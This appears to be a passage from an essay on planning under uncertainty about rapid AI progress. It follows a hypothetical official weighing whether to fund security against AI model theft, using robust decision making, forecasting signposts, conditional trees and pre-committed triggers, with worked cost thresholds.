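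At 27%, the official should accept the contractors' offer, but her decision depends heavily on the ratio of five she gave METR's report. If she had thought the finding only twice as likely in fast worlds, her estimate would have risen from 10% to only 18%, and she would have prepared in stages before considering the rejected papers. Her advisers could usefully spend their week checking that ratio.

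The cost of each possible mistake also matters. If the true probability is 10% and a gripping story makes her prepare now, she loses an average of $3 million compared with the best plan. If the true probability is 30%, she loses an average of $3 million by preparing in stages and $38 million by waiting. With these numbers, being somewhat too impressed by AI 2027 costs her much less than ignoring it.

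### Running the analysis backwards

The official didn't need an exact probability to find those thresholds. Robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, applies the same idea to problems with many uncertainties. Planners use a computer to test a plan under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, then look for what the failures have in common. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) calls this running the analysis "backward", because planners start with the decision and then work out what people would have to believe to reject it.

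They used the method with a water agency in Southern California whose 25-year plan had ignored climate change. The plan missed its cost goal in nearly 120 of 200 simulated futures. Expensive failures happened when three conditions occurred together: at least 10% less rain or snow, at least 3% less of it soaking into the ground, and a larger than expected effect of climate change on imported water.

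The agency then considered checking every five years whether the gap between supply and demand had grown past a set limit, and acting if it had. This reduced the failures to about 30 without changing anything the agency did at the start. Adding more water recycling and storage early reduced them to 25. Most of the benefit came from being ready to change course, which the official's staged plan is based on.

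The method also helped in a 2007 debate over whether Congress should renew government-backed terrorism insurance. Two government agencies had estimated that the programme would cost taxpayers money, assuming that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied this assumption along with 16 others and found that the insurance saved money in most cases where Congress paid those owners anything. RAND could therefore show how much the result depended on a future Congress's decision without having to predict that decision. Congress renewed the programme.

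The 120 failures don't mean that the water plan had a 60% chance of failing, because the researchers chose which futures to include. The method also needs a reasonable model of how actions lead to results. Engineers have good models of reservoirs, but nobody has a good model of how spies, AI companies and governments would respond to each other. The official can still vary the numbers in her table and see which ones change her choice.

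### A plan for more than one date

After METR's report, Mowshowitz proposed a test that works well here. A plan is bad if it would run out of time should superintelligence arrive in 2027, or if it relies on the crucial events happening that year and has no fallback if they take longer. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence that year as the baseline.

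Waiting fails the first half of this test. Preparing now does better, but even the rushed programme won't finish until the end of 2027, so the official also needs some crude protection within weeks. The rushed programme could fail the second half if she spends everything on building it and can't afford the guards in 2030. Before she signs the contract, she should set aside several years of running costs.

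Sarma and colleagues suggest dividing such a budget into two groups. The first is spending that is useful whenever advanced AI arrives, such as hiring people who can evaluate AI systems. The second is spending that makes sense only if advanced AI arrives around particular dates, and officials should state which dates they are assuming. For our official, vetting staff belongs in the first group and the $10 million for finishing early belongs in the second, so she will know to cut the $10 million if the evidence turns against rapid AI progress.

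She should also plan for the theft to succeed. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which limits how much guarding a few of them can achieve. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) adds that companies spend too little on resilience because they would bear the costs while everyone shared the benefits. A government therefore has good reason to fund it.

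Suppose that for $2 million she could help hospitals and power companies repair their software faster, which would cut the damage from any theft by a quarter. If she waits, the faster repairs would save $50 million in a fast world, so they are worth the money if the probability of that world is above 4%. If she prepares now, there is less damage left to prevent and they would save only $10 million, so the probability must be above 20%. At 27%, they are worth buying either way. They would also help if criminals used a public model, which her guards couldn't keep from them.

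Many of these resilience measures will arrive too late if AI goes from research assistant to superintelligence in a few months. Kapoor and colleagues expect the slow pace of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects, but it also slows down hospitals that need to repair their software.

### Choosing signposts

War games and scenarios often end without identifying what to watch for. In September 2019, a few months before the Covid pandemic began, the US Naval War College ran a game about a respiratory epidemic spreading through cities. According to Lawfare, the game revealed important features of how people would make decisions but produced no usable probabilities.

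Scoblic and Tetlock propose connecting each scenario to a cluster of short-term questions that forecasters can answer. For "Triumphant China", one of four RAND scenarios for China in 2050 that they use, the questions include whether China would control a particular Taiwanese-held island at the end of 2020 and whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. Neither happened. One such answer means little, but if the forecasts in a cluster all move the same way, a government has reason to reconsider its strategy.

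This method can warn planners before an event happens, for example when good forecasters raise its probability from 10% to 20%. Using several different questions also protects planners from their own bad judgement about what matters. Scoblic and Tetlock cite an analysis of nearly two million State Department cables from the 1970s, which found that diplomats were often bad at recognising which events would prove historically important.

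A useful signpost has to be reasonably likely to appear and change her estimate when it does. Suppose one signpost has a 1% chance of appearing but would raise her probability from 27% to 87%. If it doesn't appear, her estimate barely moves, so on average it shifts her estimate by about one percentage point. Another has a 40% chance of appearing, and would raise her estimate to 45% if it appeared and lower it to 15% if it didn't, an average shift of about 14 points. The second signpost could also change her plan, because 15% is below the 20% threshold for preparing now.

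The Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional trees, a method for finding such questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They asked each person to name events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change their answer, sometimes assuming that an earlier event had happened. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds.

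They compared some of these questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Among questions that would have answers by 2030, theirs were on average nine times more informative. But even their best question for 2030 earned only 3.6% of the highest possible score, so on average the superforecasters expected its answer to change their minds very little. The score takes into account how likely each event is, so an unlikely event could still change their minds a great deal if it happened. The sample was small, and the scores depend on how much people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they do in 2030. The process also took a lot of work, but the official could get much of the benefit by interviewing two colleagues who disagree and writing one question for each.

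She should choose colleagues from both sides. The superforecasters in the study, who doubted that AI would cause extinction, cared most about concrete harms, while the worried experts also cared about whether AI systems had the right goals. If she picks signposts that only worried people find convincing, the sceptics in her department will dismiss them when they appear. Her final list might look like this:

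| Signpost | What it would suggest | What she would do |
|---|---|---|
| By June 2027, outside researchers find that AI makes progress at a leading company three times as fast | A fast world is likelier | Add crude protection at once |
| In September 2027, expert reviewers still reject nearly all research papers written by AI agents | A slow world is likelier | Stop paying to finish early |
| A public model matches the best secret models of three months earlier | A theft matters less | Move money from guards to resilience |

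Planners should then use the forecasts to revise the scenarios. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, 2026) describes a method that breaks scenarios into signals and turns these into forecasting questions. Planners then feed the probabilities and the forecasters' reasons back into the scenarios, and revise a scenario if a result contradicts an important assumption. This prevents a scenario written in 2025 from shaping a 2028 budget after half its premises have failed.

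### Should a signpost force her to act?

Mengesha wants governments, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to file "if-then" plans in advance. Each organisation would state what would trigger a response, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. Organisations might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act. This would make it harder for them to explain away a warning that had become inconvenient.

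Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic "trip wires" and would instead use indicators to guide regular reviews. AI has already reached many thresholds that would once have seemed remarkable, such as passing professional exams, and no single one led to a dramatic change in policy. People dispute what a threshold means when AI reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody could have foreseen.

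But the same history is also a reason to commit in advance, since reviews without commitments let governments carry on as before each time. The official could compromise by keeping her discretion but making action the default. When a signpost appears, the response would begin within two weeks unless she signs a statement explaining why it shouldn't.

False alarms make triggers more expensive. Suppose that in 30% of slow worlds she spends the extra $10 million for nothing because of a misleading signpost. Preparing in stages then costs $7 million in slow worlds instead of $4 million, and preparing now becomes the better plan when the probability of a fast world is above 11%, instead of 20%. Mengesha warns that false alarms also damage credibility and create pressure to relax the rules. Indicators can also go out of date if nobody pays for the data and staff to maintain them.

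### Where the procedure fails

The procedure is least reliable when nobody knows how large the losses could be. If theft did ten times the damage the official assumed, preparing now would be the best plan whenever the probability of theft was above about 3%, instead of 20%. Nobody can confidently say whether a stolen model would cost $200 million or $2 billion, so that uncertainty may matter more than the work she put into her 27% estimate. If the table included human extinction, almost any precaution would look worthwhile at almost any probability. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can use this reasoning to justify nearly unlimited spending, while the harms of excessive caution, such as research that nobody pursues, are hard to see. The official can limit the problem by trying several figures for the damage and not relying on a plan that is best only with the largest.

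She also has to put a cost on losses she can't reverse, because otherwise the calculation will assume she can fix them next year. Suppose the rushed programme requires security clearances that drive away foreign researchers, who won't return if she later relaxes the rules. If losing them costs another $20 million whenever she rushes, preparing now is the best plan only at a probability above 52%, so at 27% she should prepare in stages after all. But a company can't take back a stolen model either, which is a reason to act before she is sure.

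For AI, the most serious weakness of waiting for signposts is probably that they may come too late. Her staged plan assumed the warning would come in time in 80% of fast worlds. If this falls to 50%, preparing now becomes the best plan when the probability of a fast world is above 10%. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on their assessment of Anthropic, and a company that improves its AI every few weeks could change a great deal before such a report appears. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that policymakers have the resources to act early and expand their response as conditions change. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if AI transforms society in the late 2020s.

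She can reduce this risk by choosing signposts that would appear early enough for her to respond. If her contractors need nine months to finish the programme after she gives the order, a signpost that appears six months before the danger is too late, however accurate it is. She then needs an earlier signpost, which will be less certain and produce more false alarms. If no signpost could appear early enough, preparing in stages costs more than waiting and protects her no better, so she has to choose between acting now and accepting the risk.
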